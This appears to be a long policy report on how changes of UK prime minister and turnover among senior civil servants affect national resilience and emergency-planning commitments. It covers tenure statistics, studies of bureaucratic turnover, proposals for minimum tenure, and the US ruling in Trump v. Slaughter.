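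People also disagree about how much an outgoing prime minister should do. Starmer published a Defence Investment Plan after announcing his resignation. In New Law Journal's *Constitutional conventions tested as power changes hands* (2026), Professor Graham Zellick called this a "vain attempt" to shape his successor's agenda. The objection is reasonable, since Burnham would have to find the money. But a strict ban on such decisions would halt long-term planning during every leadership contest. As a good compromise, outgoing ministers could publish what they have finished and what is overdue without making new promises. The Cabinet Office's July progress report on the Resilience Action Plan did roughly this.

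### The case for changing course

Inherited plans are often worth keeping, but voters are entitled to choose a government that disagrees. Money for a stockpile could also pay for hospital staff, and choosing between them is a political decision. A government that could fix its strategy for ten years would impose its guesses about risks on ministers whom voters had elected to do something else.

This argument is strongest after a general election. Craig (2026), in *Uncomfortable, But Not Unconstitutional*, argues that British voters now choose a government as well as a local MP, and give a party's leading team a mandate based on its manifesto. He notes that party names and emblems appear on ballot papers, and that by convention the House of Lords gives extra weight to manifesto promises. The traditional view is that voters elect only MPs, and that the government gets its authority from the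 support of the House of Commons.

If Craig is right, a prime minister who takes over between elections has a weaker claim to a mandate for change than one who has just won an election. Craig accepts that the discomfort about Burnham's position was genuine but finds nothing unconstitutional in that position. Kuenssberg reported that Burnham meant to keep broadly to Labour's 2024 manifesto. Like any prime minister, Burnham could still change how the government prepared for emergencies, but he couldn't say that voters had asked him to.

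Even a government that won an election should be careful with this argument. Manifestos rarely discuss stockpiles or disaster exercises, so a victory is very little evidence of what voters want done with them. Winning gives ministers the authority to change the plan, but they still need a reason for changing it.

The better reason for letting an inherited plan slip is often that the plan is bad. Britain would have been safer if a new prime minister had ordered a sceptical review of the 2011 influenza strategy before Covid-19. New ministers haven't staked their reputations on the old plan, so they may find it easier to admit that it is wrong. They can also ask basic questions that would embarrass the people who wrote it.

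### Telling revision from neglect

To outsiders, a government that has reconsidered a commitment can look much like one that has forgotten it, because in both cases the due date passes and nothing appears. The most useful evidence of a reconsideration is a record that someone with authority made a decision about that particular commitment and gave a reason others can check. In the invented example above, a minister might publish an estimate that the disaster has only a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Experts could dispute the estimate, but the minister would not have neglected the commitment.

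To count as a revision, a decision has to be recorded and has to address the risk the old arrangement was there to manage. Ministers might conclude that the risk is smaller than they had thought, that another body can handle it, or that they are willing to accept it. Johnson's reorganisation of the cabinet committees left a clear record, but it doesn't count as a revision because the decision wasn't about resilience.

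Whether a government is revising a plan or neglecting it also depends on what it does before the replacement is ready. New Zealand's coalition dropped one emergency management bill and wrote another, and the existing law stayed in force in the meantime. This was a slow revision. Trump's order for a new American resilience strategy also began as a revision, but it looked much more like neglect once the deadline passed without a public explanation.

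Announcing an old commitment as new is a warning sign too. Labour could have avoided suspicion about its resilience forum by saying what was wrong with the Conservative one. The Institute for Government's *How government can stop reinventing same policies* recommends that officials routinely gather evidence on earlier reforms when they develop a new policy. If officials published a short summary of that evidence, readers could see whether ministers had learned from the earlier attempt or were unaware of it.

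Some commitments will still be impossible to classify. A minister may have neither cancelled a programme nor asked about it while its staff moved to other work. The written record may then contain nothing, and only the officials who were there would know what happened.

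## How long do senior officials stay in post, and what is lost when they leave?

How long officials stay and where they go next determine whether anyone can still ask them why a commitment lapsed. In Britain they often move to another government job, and the usual staff statistics are a poor measure of these moves.

### Counting departures

Fairly few British civil servants leave the civil service each year, but many move to another post or department within it, according to the Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service*. In 2021/22 the Cabinet Office lost more than a quarter of its workforce, but almost three-quarters of those who left moved elsewhere in the civil service.

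The official annual statistics miss most turnover in senior posts. The Cabinet Office's *Quality and Methodology Information for Civil Service Statistics 2026* (2026) explains that they count people who joined or left the civil service in the 12 months to 31 March. A director who left emergency planning for a job at the tax authority would appear in neither group. The Institute for Government also counts moves between departments. It thinks moves within departments are far more common, but nobody publishes the number. An official can therefore leave resilience work for another post in the same department without appearing in any published turnover figures.

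The data on senior officials are better. The Senior Salaries Review Body advises the government on their pay and receives unpublished figures from the Cabinet Office. The table uses figures from the Senior Salaries Review Body (2026), and each row includes everyone in the row above.

| Share of the senior civil service who, in one year… | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 5.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
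| Left for any reason | 14.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Left or moved department | 20.8% | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| Left, moved department or changed job within one | 25.2% | 19.6% | 17.8% |

Turnover in 2024–25 was therefore between 3.7% and 17.8%, depending on the definition. The last row is the most relevant to a strategy, because a director who moves to another team has stopped working on it. It is also the least reliable, because departments record internal job changes differently. The Review Body thinks the true figure is probably higher, possibly much higher. The figures also leave out moves caused by reorganising departments, so they would not show the disruption when Andy Burnham broke up the science and technology department in July 2026.

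All four measures have fallen since 2022–23, and there are two main explanations. The Review Body thinks part of the improvement may come from an expectation, introduced in July 2022, that most senior officials will stay in a post for at least three years. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that turnover across the whole civil service fell from 12.7% to 8.9% in one year, mainly because fewer people moved between departments. It suggests that recruitment freezes may have left staff with fewer jobs to move to, and warns the government not to conclude that it has solved the problem. If the freezes are the explanation, turnover should rise again when departments start hiring.

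In 2024/25, 454 Cabinet Office staff left the civil service, almost the same number as the year before. *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter* (Markson, 2026) reported that the department then shrank by the equivalent of 800 full-time staff, from 6,190 to 5,390, between September and December 2025, after offering people money to leave. The totals don't show how many of those who left had worked on resilience.

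These departures show why it is hard to test whether officials leave because of a transition. The Cabinet Office announced its first exit scheme in December 2024, five months after Labour won the election, and most of the departures came a year later. A count of departures in the weeks around the election would not have included them. The previous Conservative government had also wanted a smaller civil service, so many of these people might have left whoever won.

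### How long a posting lasts

The best-known figures come from the Institute for Government's *Moving on*, published in January 2019, which estimated that excessive turnover cost the government up to £74 million a year. *Moving On Staff Turnover*, the Institute of Public Administration's summary of the report, gives the full range as £36 million to £74 million. The estimate covers the cost of recruiting people, training them and losing some of their work while they learn, but only for turnover above a normal level. It does not include the cost of any bad decisions that inexperienced officials make.

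The Institute for Government thought these indirect costs were higher. *First degree churn* (Sasse, 2019) reported that, of 73 projects in the government's major projects portfolio since 2012, only four still had their original senior official in charge by 2016, and more than half had gone through three or more officials. Universal Credit, a reform of welfare payments, had five in one year. A scheme for paying farmers had four in three years, and the two projects together wasted almost £200 million. This suggests that turnover harms projects, but officials also leave projects, or lose control of them, because the projects are already failing.

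*Moving on* also said, mistakenly, that senior civil servants stayed in a post for less than two years on average, an error that still causes confusion. After the Cabinet Office objected, the Institute for Government corrected the claim to say that they *had been* in post for less than two years on average. Sasse's article made the same mistake, claiming that senior officials changed roles every two years on average.

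The average time officials have been in post so far can be much shorter than the time they stay in total. If 48 directors each stay for exactly four years and one leaves every month, then on any given day some will have just arrived and others will be about to leave, so their average time in post so far will be about two years. A survey that reported this figure as their tenure would understate it by about half.

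In 2025 the median senior civil servant had been in post for 2.7 years, up from 1.9 years in 2021–22. Nobody publishes the average length of a completed posting, but we can make rough estimates. If officials are equally likely to leave in any year, however long they have been in post, a median of 2.7 years so far implies an average completed posting of just under four years. Annual turnover of 17.8% implies a longer average of 5.6 years (1 ÷ 0.178). The two estimates probably differ because turnover used to be higher and because departments don't record every move. The true average is probably nearer four years than two.

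The corrected figures cast doubt on the common claim that officials change jobs faster than they did in the 1960s. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2024* (2024) quotes Lord Fulton's complaint, in his 1968 report on the civil service, that key officials rarely stayed in one job longer than two or three years. Sasse argued that fifty years later they were moving even faster. But the figures don't prove that tenure has lengthened, because Fulton was describing a different group of officials and using a different measure.

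In 2024–25, 7.0% of senior officials who work on policy left the senior civil service, compared with 13.9% of those in digital, data and technology. Teams planning for a major cyber attack may therefore lose experts faster than teams planning for a flood.

### The heads of the central unit

Most heads of the Cabinet Office's central resilience unit have stayed in post for close to the estimated time. The table is a reconstruction of their tenures, and some dates are approximate.

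| Head | Post | Dates | Transition near the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Mann, Christina Scott and Campbell McCafferty, in turn | Director, Civil Contingencies Secretariat | 2004 to summer 2016 | None in 2004; later handovers uncertain |
| Katharine Hammond | Same | August 2016 to August 2020 | Yes, Theresa May, a month earlier |
| Roger Hargreaves | Same, then director of the COBR Unit | About December 2020 to at least June 2023 | No |
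| Head of Resilience | Resilience Directorate | In post by December 2023; directorate merged in 2025 | Uncertain |
| Director | COBR Directorate | Since 2025 | No |

Three directors appear to have held the post over the 12 years before Hammond, averaging four years each, and Hammond also stayed for four. Four years is short for a ten-year strategy, but much longer than the ten-month average for recent ministers in charge of resilience.

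These departures show little sign of clustering around changes of government. Hammond's arrival came closest to a change of government, but its timing has a simpler explanation. *Witness Statement of Katharine Hammond* (Hammond, 2023) says that her previous job was deputy secretary to the Iraq Inquiry, which published its report in July 2016, a week before May became prime minister. Hammond left more than a year after Boris Johnson took office. Hargreaves stayed through the arrivals of both Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak and was still in post in June 2023.

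With so few handovers, one or two missing dates could change this conclusion. Mann's exact departure date would be useful, because a departure in the months around the 2010 election would be a second possible match. The record after 2023 is also sparse, and it is not clear when Hargreaves left or how long anyone has run the merged directorate.

The worst-timed gap between directors came in the second half of 2020, as Covid-19 cases were rising again, and was unrelated to a change of government. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023), Hargreaves describes an "interregnum" of about four months between Hammond and himself. The damage may have been limited, since a separate Covid Taskforce was running much of the response by the time he arrived. But with a gap like this, the old director can't spend a week handing over to the new one, so someone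 else has to remember what needs passing on.

Reorganisation has probably disrupted the post more than resignations have, because the Cabinet Office split the unit under Hargreaves and later merged it again. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *The UK's national security machinery* (2023), Lord Harris of Haringey, a Labour peer, thought highly of the new directorate but said that its head answered to two bosses and was less senior than people had expected when the post was created. He doubted that she had enough influence. An official in that position could stay for ten years and still be unable to make other departments act.

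Some officials outside the central unit have stayed longer. Emma Reed, a director at the health department, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she had been in post for more than five years, since February 2018. Kathy Oldham was still Greater Manchester's chief resilience officer in December 2023, in a role that dated from 2017. Even so, the influenza board in Reed's department stopped meeting for two years soon after she arrived.

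### What leaves with a person

Alastair Stark and Brian Head's *Institutional amnesia and public policy* (2019) uses "institutional amnesia" for cases where governments no longer remember, or no longer record, useful lessons from the past. These are separate problems, because a new director can find a written lesson after everyone involved has left, but an unrecorded one may disappear with the last person who knew it.

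When officials leave, the reasons behind their decisions are easily lost. Suppose a file records that the government will stockpile enough protective equipment for 15 weeks, but not that officials wanted 25 weeks and the Treasury refused, or that 15 weeks' worth was all the warehouse could hold. A new director who doesn't know this could defend the number as if it came from careful research, or cut it to save money without realising that her predecessors already thought it was too low.

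Working relationships are harder to write down. Oldham told the joint committee that local government holds many of the relationships needed to carry out the national strategy, and that central government sometimes assumes local areas have capabilities they lack. An official who has run exercises with a region for years will know which assumptions are wrong and whom to call. *‘Regrettable losses’ in senior civil service jump to 83%* (Markson, 2025) reports a similar concern from the Senior Salaries Review Body, which warned in 2025 that too many senior posts were held by people still building their expertise and networks.

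According to Sasse, most people become fully productive after about a year in a job and stay that way for about three more. By this rule of thumb, someone who stays for four years instead of two is fully productive for three-quarters of their time in post instead of half.

A new director also needs to know what remains unfinished. Lord Maude, a Cabinet Office minister from 2010 to 2015, told the joint committee that the government records this much better during a crisis than at other times. In COBR meetings, he said, officials put each action on a screen with a name and a deadline beside it. The minutes of ordinary cabinet committees typically have no action points, names or deadlines. He recalled that when he asked civil servants why they had not carried out one committee's decision, they said they hadn't thought it "a very strong mandate".

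Most resilience work happens between crises, under the weaker system. An up-to-date list naming the person responsible for each action would have been useful after Exercise Cygnus, even if every official had stayed in post for ten years.

Good records can replace a surprising amount of personal memory. Hargreaves was working on cruise ships and freight at the transport department when the pandemic began, but he later had to give the Covid-19 inquiry the Cabinet Office's account of the years before the pandemic. With help from lawyers and colleagues, he produced a detailed history of boards, meetings and missed deadlines. However, the inquiry had legal powers and the Cabinet Office had months to prepare. A newly arrived director dealing with a power failure has only a few minutes and can consult only the people in the room.

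A team loses more knowledge when its members leave all at once than when they leave one at a time. If one member of a team of ten goes, the other nine can explain the work to the replacement. The Institute for Government found that the teams responsible for welfare policy at the Treasury and for homelessness at the housing ministry had changed almost entirely within three years. Keeping one senior person in a team like that would help, and so would spacing out the departures.

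### A duty to keep going

Maude, who published a review of civil service governance in November 2023, also argued that officials have a "stewardship obligation", a duty to keep improving the civil service and to carry out agreed reforms whichever party is in power. He was at first unsure whether this duty should cover resilience. By the time he spoke to the committee in December 2023, he strongly believed it should, because emergency plans have to outlast elections. He wanted to remove the "alibi" that ministers aren't interested.

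Under Maude's proposal, a department would still have had to stop work on a reform if ministers told it to. But the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the service, would have questioned the head of the civil service about what had stopped and reported to Parliament every year. Maude wanted to rely on publicity because he thought a new legal duty would put officials in conflict with the government they served.

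His own experience supports part of this argument. He held his post for five years, an unusually long time, and cared a great deal about reforming the civil service, but many of his changes didn't last after he left. If even a powerful and interested minister can't make reforms last, it makes sense to look for someone else who can. However, the minister who published his report left the government the same day, and ministers said its main proposals would be a distraction.

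Deciding how much to spend on unfinished work is political, even if keeping an accurate list of it isn't, so Maude goes too far when he says that there is "no politics or ideology" in emergency planning. A duty of stewardship would work best if it required officials to maintain the plans and records and tell each new minister what was overdue. It would be harder to justify if officials used it to protect a particular budget.

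The duty would also need to remain in force when officials change. A permanent secretary could accept responsibility for a strategy and move to another department a year later, leaving a successor to explain any missed deadlines. Parliament would need to be able to question both officials.

### Does turnover cause worse results?

It is hard to show that departures do harm, because people often leave departments that are badly run, short of money or about to be abolished, and those departments would probably perform badly even if everyone stayed. Researchers have dealt with this partly by studying close elections, where chance plays a large part in deciding who wins.

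The best-known study is *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), by Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco. They compared Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with ones where it narrowly won. These places should be similar in most other ways, so later differences are probably due to the change of party.

A new party replaced far more staff, including staff below the top level. Municipal schools were about 28 percentage points more likely to get a new head teacher, and their pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower than they would otherwise have been. This is like a pupil falling from the 50th percentile nationally to the 47th or 48th. Schools in the same places but outside the mayor's control had no such drop, so another local cause is unlikely.

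This is good evidence that a change of party can damage a public service, but weaker evidence that staff turnover causes the damage, because a new mayor can also change budgets and policies. The evidence comes from close elections, and a landslide might have different effects.

Guillermo Toral used the same method in *Turnover* (2024) to study the weeks between a Brazilian mayor's defeat and the winner's first day. In those weeks, defeated governments dismissed temporary workers and hired more permanent ones, and their municipalities provided less health care. Transition plans that begin on the new government's first day may therefore begin too late, as they would have for the American pandemic office.

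Christopher Piper and David Lewis found in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2023) that American agencies tended to perform worse when leadership posts stayed vacant for a long time. Federal agencies are closer to resilience work than schools are, but it is harder to know what caused what. Studies of this kind often measure performance by officials' opinions, and officials may be gloomier when they have no boss. Struggling agencies may also find it harder to attract leaders.

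A change of government can hurt performance even when officials stay in post. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), matched the personnel records of US federal officials from 1997 to 2019 with their voter registrations. Political appointees came and went with each president, but there was no such pattern among career civil servants. The researchers also followed procurement officers, who manage government contracts, as presidents changed. When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns on their contracts were about 8% larger than the average overrun.

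The researchers think these officers were less motivated under a president they disagreed with. If so, an official who stays through a transition keeps her knowledge but may work less hard to apply it. British officials don't register with a party, so nobody can easily repeat the study in Whitehall. Whatever her politics, an official who has spent three years on a strategy might still lose heart when a new minister orders a review of it.

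### The case for movement

Some turnover is good for a strategy, most obviously because people take what they know with them. Hargreaves saw the start of the pandemic from a lead government department before he joined the central unit, so he knew, as someone who had spent ten years in the unit would not, how Cabinet Office instructions looked to the people who had to follow them. An official who leaves resilience for the Treasury may also become a useful ally when the next budget is due.

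Quasi-experimental evidence suggests that moving good managers between offices can raise productivity. In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (2022), Alessandra Fenizia studied the Italian social security agency, which rotates managers between its offices. An office's productivity rose by about 10% when it got a manager who was one standard deviation better. Much of the gain came from older workers who chose to retire when the new manager took over. Fenizia estimated that the agency could increase its output by at least 6.9% by sending its best managers to its largest and most productive offices. The finding may apply less to resilience officials, because a new manager can understand a claims office faster than a classified risk assessment. But it suggests that the quality of the officials who stay matters as well as how long they stay.

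Departures can also remove people who are bad at their jobs. The Institute for Government, despite its long campaign against excessive turnover, wants departments to remove weak performers more often and bring in people with new ideas. These aims are compatible if managers choose who goes, but the people who leave are often the ones managers would rather keep. In 2024–25, the civil service classed 60% of the senior officials who resigned as "regrettable losses", based on ratings of their performance and potential, down from 83% the year before. The 2024–25 figure covers only 62 people.

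The most persuasive argument that turnover can help resilience is that new officials, like new ministers, may question old assumptions. Hammond and Sir Chris Wormald were in post for years before Covid-19, but Britain kept planning for influenza.

However, ordinary turnover in Whitehall may not bring much of this challenge. Of the 845 people who joined the senior civil service in 2024–25, about 79% were promoted from inside the civil service and 11% came from private companies. That year, 7.1% of outsiders resigned, compared with 2.9% of insiders. A strategy can therefore have several directors in a row who all learned to think about risk inside the civil service. Asking outside experts to criticise the plans would bring in new ideas more reliably, and wouldn't require the director to leave.

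### From schools to emergency planning

The Brazilian results don't transfer easily to British resilience posts. Brazilian mayors can replace head teachers and many other staff, while a British minister who takes office after an election inherits the previous government's officials. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco conclude that party turnover can do harm where the bureaucracy has little protection from politics. Their study is better evidence for keeping Britain's existing protections than for adding new ones. It applies more directly to the American system of political appointees.

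A decline in emergency planning is also harder to detect than a decline in teaching. Schools teach every day, and a test can detect a small decline within a year, but an emergency planning unit might get a little worse for a decade before a disaster revealed it. Even if turnover harmed British preparedness as much as it harmed Brazilian test scores, nobody would have the data to notice.

The effect could also be larger. A new head teacher in Brazil can ask colleagues at nearby schools how things work, but there is only one COBR Directorate, and a few people may hold most of what the government knows about tasks such as restarting the electricity grid after a total failure. On the other hand, resilience officials have manuals, exercises and a public list of responsibilities to fall back on, and local responders and infrastructure companies hold much of the practical knowledge.

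Researchers could learn more by studying resilience posts directly. The Cabinet Office, which already holds most of the personnel records, could list every official who has led on a major risk since 2010, with start and end dates, and compare the list with the dates on which departments finished or missed their commitments. If commitments slipped more often in the year after a lead official left than in other years, that would be far better evidence than test scores from Brazil. The comparison would have to allow for emergencies such as Covid-19, which moved people and delayed work at the same time.

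## Would a minimum tenure for senior resilience posts work?

A minimum tenure is meant to protect a strategy from the loss of experienced officials by setting a period that they should, or must, serve before moving to another post. Britain already has one for most senior officials, and it should cover whoever runs the COBR Directorate. But it is weak, and it restrains only the official, not ministers. In early 2026 Keir Starmer parted with two of the country's most senior civil servants when each had served about a quarter of a five-year term.

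### Where the idea comes from

Published proposals for a minimum tenure specifically in resilience posts are hard to find and may not exist. The idea comes from general civil service reform. The Institute for Government, in *Who runs Whitehall* (2024), suggested that the government consider "formal minimum terms of service" for senior officials, bonuses for reaching project milestones, and financial penalties for leaving before an agreed date. It also wanted a history of staying in post to count towards promotion.

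The closest thing to a minimum tenure in emergency management comes from Australia. According to the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, a research centre, a review recommended that the national emergency agency find ways, "including incentives", to reduce turnover in critical secretariat posts. The recommendation did not include a minimum period.

British critics of the resilience system have mostly asked for changes other than a minimum tenure. At a hearing of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, *UK Resilience* (2023), James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted a chief risk officer with authority across government. Lord Harris thought it would have been important to put a director-general, one grade above a director, in charge of resilience. ICPEM's *UK National Resilience* quotes a proposal for an "institutional memory bank", a digital library of the lessons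 from major exercises and emergencies. In July 2026 the UK Resilience Academy published standards for senior resilience leaders, but as described in Civil Service World's *Senior officials asked to upskill on resilience competencies*, they cover skills, not length of service.

A more senior head of resilience might do more good than a longer-serving one. But the present minimum tenure covers only deputy directors and directors, so raising the post to director-general would take it out of the scheme.

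### Four kinds of commitment

People use "minimum tenure" for several arrangements that have very different effects.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who can waive it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The official, by custom only | The department | Nothing formal, perhaps a worse chance of promotion |
| Contractual minimum | The official | The department, as employer | Repaying a bonus or another agreed sum |
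| Fixed term | Neither side firmly, since it mainly sets an end date | The prime minister, who can extend it | For the official, usually nothing; for the government, perhaps severance pay and bad publicity |
| Removal protection | The minister or president | The legislature, by changing the law | A court case, which may end in reinstatement |

Even a contract can't make an official stay, because English courts don't order employees to carry on working. A contractual minimum tenure therefore puts a price on leaving early, which a rival employer may be happy to pay.

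A fixed term is the easiest of these to misunderstand. A five-year term usually means that the posting ends after five years unless someone extends it, not that the official is guaranteed to stay that long.

Reformers in India want a minimum tenure to protect officials from ministers, because politicians there often transfer officials they find inconvenient. Indian Masterminds' *Will Modi govt emulate Rohit Sharma, Virat Kohli and Jadeja* recounts how 85 former officials took the matter to the Supreme Court, which said in 2013 that fixed tenure would promote professionalism and efficiency. British reformers mostly want to stop officials from choosing to leave, which calls for a rule that binds officials rather than ministers.

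### The three-year expectation

The July 2022 expectation that officials stay in post for three years applies by default to directors and deputy directors, though the manager filling the post sets the exact length to suit the work. The UK Government's *Government evidence to the Senior Salaries Review Body* (2025) explains that managers can make exceptions for business needs or personal circumstances, and that the official's contract does not change. The government is relying on a change in culture to keep officials in post.

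In early 2022 the Cabinet Office said the scheme would cover all senior civil servants, according to Civil Service World's *'Milestone-based reward' policy aimed at boosting SCS retention halted amid rising churn*. By the time it began, it excluded the top two grades and anyone in a temporary role. The second group is fairly large. Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2025) reproduces an answer showing that the department had 60 deputy directors and 21 directors serving temporarily on 31 March 2025.

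The evidence on compliance is poor. All 17 Whitehall departments give new directors and deputy directors an expected length of service, but this doesn't show whether they stay that long. In the House of Commons debate *Civil Service Staff Turnover* (2023), the minister John Glen promised a review of the initial impact by July 2024 and a fuller one in July 2025. In October 2025 the government was still reviewing the initial impact and had postponed the fuller review to July 2026.

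At least 17.8% of senior officials left their posts in 2024–25. If that rate continued and everyone was equally likely to leave, roughly 56% would still be in post after three years (0.822 × 0.822 × 0.822). The other 44% or so would miss the minimum, although some of them would be retiring or would have permission to move. In the same evidence, the government said that senior officials still seemed to move too often "without reference to business need", and that existing incentives made this worse.

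The officials who own major projects usually have a more specific commitment. Their appointment letters typically say how long they should serve, often until the project reaches a particular milestone. It isn't clear how many stay that long. The Institute for Government found that few projects kept their original owner, but some of those projects began before these letters were introduced. Public Finance's *Whitehall churn risking projects and taxpayers’ money, says PAC* (2023) reports that the chair of the Public Accounts Committee was still warning about turnover on multi-billion-pound programmes, but it doesn't give the share of owners who served as long as their letters specified.

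It still makes sense to tie tenure to a milestone, because some parts of resilience work can be finished even though the work as a whole never is. A director who runs a national exercise could agree to stay until departments have acted on its main lessons, which would be more useful than staying for a fixed number of years. But more than three years after Exercise Cygnus, departments had still not finished acting on most of its lessons, so a director with this agreement would have had to stay even longer.

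### Five-year terms at the top

Permanent secretaries have had five-year terms in their contracts since 2014. The prime minister decides whether to renew them, and there is no presumption of renewal. Parallel Parliament's *Permanent Secretaries* (2025) gives the start and end dates for the 43 people who held posts at this rank in May 2025, which can be used to see how the system works in practice.

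Extensions are fairly common. Six of the 43 had already served more than five years, including the heads of the transport, environment and welfare departments. The 2024 election also had little visible effect on turnover. Eight people had taken up their posts since Labour won, and a steady five-year rotation would have produced seven or eight new appointments.

This broadly fits what Lord Sedwill told the House of Lords Constitution Committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament. He said that the civil service usually asks permanent secretaries to stay through an election to provide continuity, and that more of them leave in the following year. Three people on the list were due to leave the civil service in summer 2025, before their terms ended:

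- Dame Jenny Harries, who ran the UK Health Security Agency, had nine months or so left.
- Sarah Munby, at the science and technology department, had served about half of her term.
- Tamara Finkelstein, at the environment department, was six years into an extended term of ten.

Between them, these three organisations dealt with infectious disease, advanced AI and flooding. A strategy for extreme risks would have needed the heads of all three organisations.

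Other terms ended early because their holders moved within government. Antonia Romeo began a five-year term as head of a department in April 2025 and became cabinet secretary ten months later. Clive Maxwell's term at the energy department was due to run until November 2027, but the July 2026 reorganisation moved him to his new agency. Cat Little's term at the Cabinet Office was due to run until April 2029, but her interim successor starts in January 2027. Including the two removals in 2026, at least eight of the 43 terms will have ended early within 20 months of the list's publication.

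### Wormald and Robbins

Sir Chris Wormald's term as cabinet secretary was due to end in December 2029, but he left on 12 February 2026, after 14 months. Sir Olly Robbins, the permanent under-secretary at the Foreign Office, had a term until January 2030 but had left the post by late April 2026, after about 15 months.

Accounts of why they left differ. Officially, Wormald left by mutual agreement, but Prospect's *Labour’s dizzying game of Whitehall musical chairs* (2026), an opinion column, says Starmer sacked both men. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s top civil servant quits in fresh upheaval for PM Starmer*, officials told Bloomberg that some in Labour saw Wormald as an obstacle to change. The Institute for Government thought Wormald had failed in the tasks Starmer gave him, but that Starmer had fallen short too.

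Robbins ostensibly lost his job for approving Peter Mandelson's security clearance as ambassador to Washington despite confidential concerns. The Prospect columnist objects that Robbins was only carrying out an appointment Starmer had already announced. This defence is reasonable, though the columnist had worked with both officials and admired them.

A minimum tenure would not have applied to either man, because neither chose to move. A rule protecting officials for a few months after a change of government would not have kept them in post either, because both had taken up their posts under Starmer and the government had not changed since.

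A five-year term gives less security than it appears to. According to Parallel Parliament's *Permanent Secretaries* (2025), most permanent secretaries have permanent contracts with the civil service and a fixed tenure only in their current post. A prime minister can therefore, in principle, end the posting without ending the career, but there are few jobs left for someone who has just been cabinet secretary.

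Members of the House of Lords Constitution Committee had earlier warned that officials and ministers might turn over at the same time, according to Civil Service World's *Recent perm sec sackings show there aren't sufficient safeguards*. They approved of ministers' existing role in appointments but not of the way some officials had left, and they suspected that ministers wanted to assert their authority. The government replied that impartiality matters but so does the relationship between ministers and the most senior officials, according to Parallel Parliament's *Permanent Secretaries* (2024).

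Removing one official also disrupts other posts. Romeo left her department to replace Wormald, so his exit cut short two terms. Civil Service World's *Be visible, be robust* counts three cabinet secretaries in under eighteen months and criticises ministers for telling civil servants to take risks, then ending their leader's career. Officials who conclude that taking risks could end their own careers may be slow to tell a new minister that the emergency plans don't work.

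### The chance of covering a transition

Suppose an official serves a fixed term of *T* years and one transition falls at random within it. To be useful, the official should have at least a year's experience when the new government arrives and at least a year left to help it. The transition must therefore fall outside the first and last years, and the chance of that is (*T* − 2)/*T*.

An official on a two-year term is always either too new or about to leave. The chance of being neither is 50% with a four-year term and 60% with a five-year term. These figures assume that everyone serves the whole term.

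Without a fixed term, if 17.8% of officials leave each year, the chance that the person in post has served a year and will stay for another is 0.822 × 0.822, or about 68%. That turnover rate is probably too low. The median time in post so far, 2.7 years, implies an annual departure rate of about 23%, which lowers the chance to 60%.

| Arrangement | Chance that the post-holder has served a year and will stay another |
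|---|---|
| Two-year fixed term | 0% |
| Three-year fixed term | 33% |
| Four-year fixed term | 50% |
| Five-year fixed term | 60% |
| No fixed term, recent turnover | 60–68% |
| Three-year minimum that everyone serves, then recent turnover | 71–75% |

So a five-year term that everybody completed would do no better than the present arrangements, and a four-year term would do worse. Without an end date, some officials stay for eight or ten years, offsetting many of those who leave after one or two, and a fixed term would shorten these long postings. Lord Maude's 2023 review proposed four-year contracts for all senior civil servants, together with minimum terms. On these figures, unless ministers often renewed the contracts, his plan could make a new government less likely to find an experienced director in post.

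A true minimum helps only if people don't treat it as the normal time to leave. If every director left the day after their third anniversary in the post, the figure in the last row would fall to 33%. The calculation also assumes that departures are unrelated to transitions and spread evenly over time, which is only roughly true.

Governments can do better by timing appointments around elections. The next British general election must take place by the summer of 2029, so a director who started a five-year term in mid-2027 would have at least a year's experience at any election from mid-2028 onwards, and about three years left if the election came at the latest possible date. But five of the six changes of prime minister between 2016 and 2026 came without a general election, and nobody could have timed a director's term to fit Liz Truss's arrival and departure in 2022.

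The record of those ten years shows how much depends on lucky timing. If the head of resilience had served consecutive five-year terms starting on 1 January, then for most choices of starting year the holder would have served at least a year, and had at least a year left, at four of the six changes of prime minister. With terms starting in 2012, 2017 and 2022, this would have been true at only two. Truss and Rishi Sunak would have taken office in the first year of a term, and Theresa May and Andy Burnham in the last.

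Tying the commitment to the transition itself would be simpler. The convention that permanent secretaries stay through an election could also cover the director of the COBR Directorate and the lead officials for the largest risks, and it could apply when the prime minister changes between elections. These officials would not leave their posts voluntarily between the day a prime minister announces a departure and six months after the successor arrives, except for illness or family reasons. This would have few drawbacks.

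Keeping a senior official in post through a transition does not guarantee results. Katharine Hammond had been at the Civil Contingencies Secretariat for almost three years when Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019, and she stayed for just over a year afterwards, but Johnson still abolished the resilience sub-committee.

### How far American law can protect officials

Congress has tried harder than Parliament to stop political leaders from removing officials, but it has recently lost much of its power to do so. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By law, the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with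 his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how other officials use it and so must be able to dismiss them at will. The majority overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from such dismissal. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution has no clause on removing such officials and that Congress had relied on independent agencies for more than a century.

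CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that more than two dozen agencies have multi-member boards with similar protection against removal. The Court had already struck down this protection for the single heads of two agencies, in 2020 and 2021. So a resilience agency with regulatory powers could no longer expect the courts to protect its leaders from removal, whether it had one head or a board.

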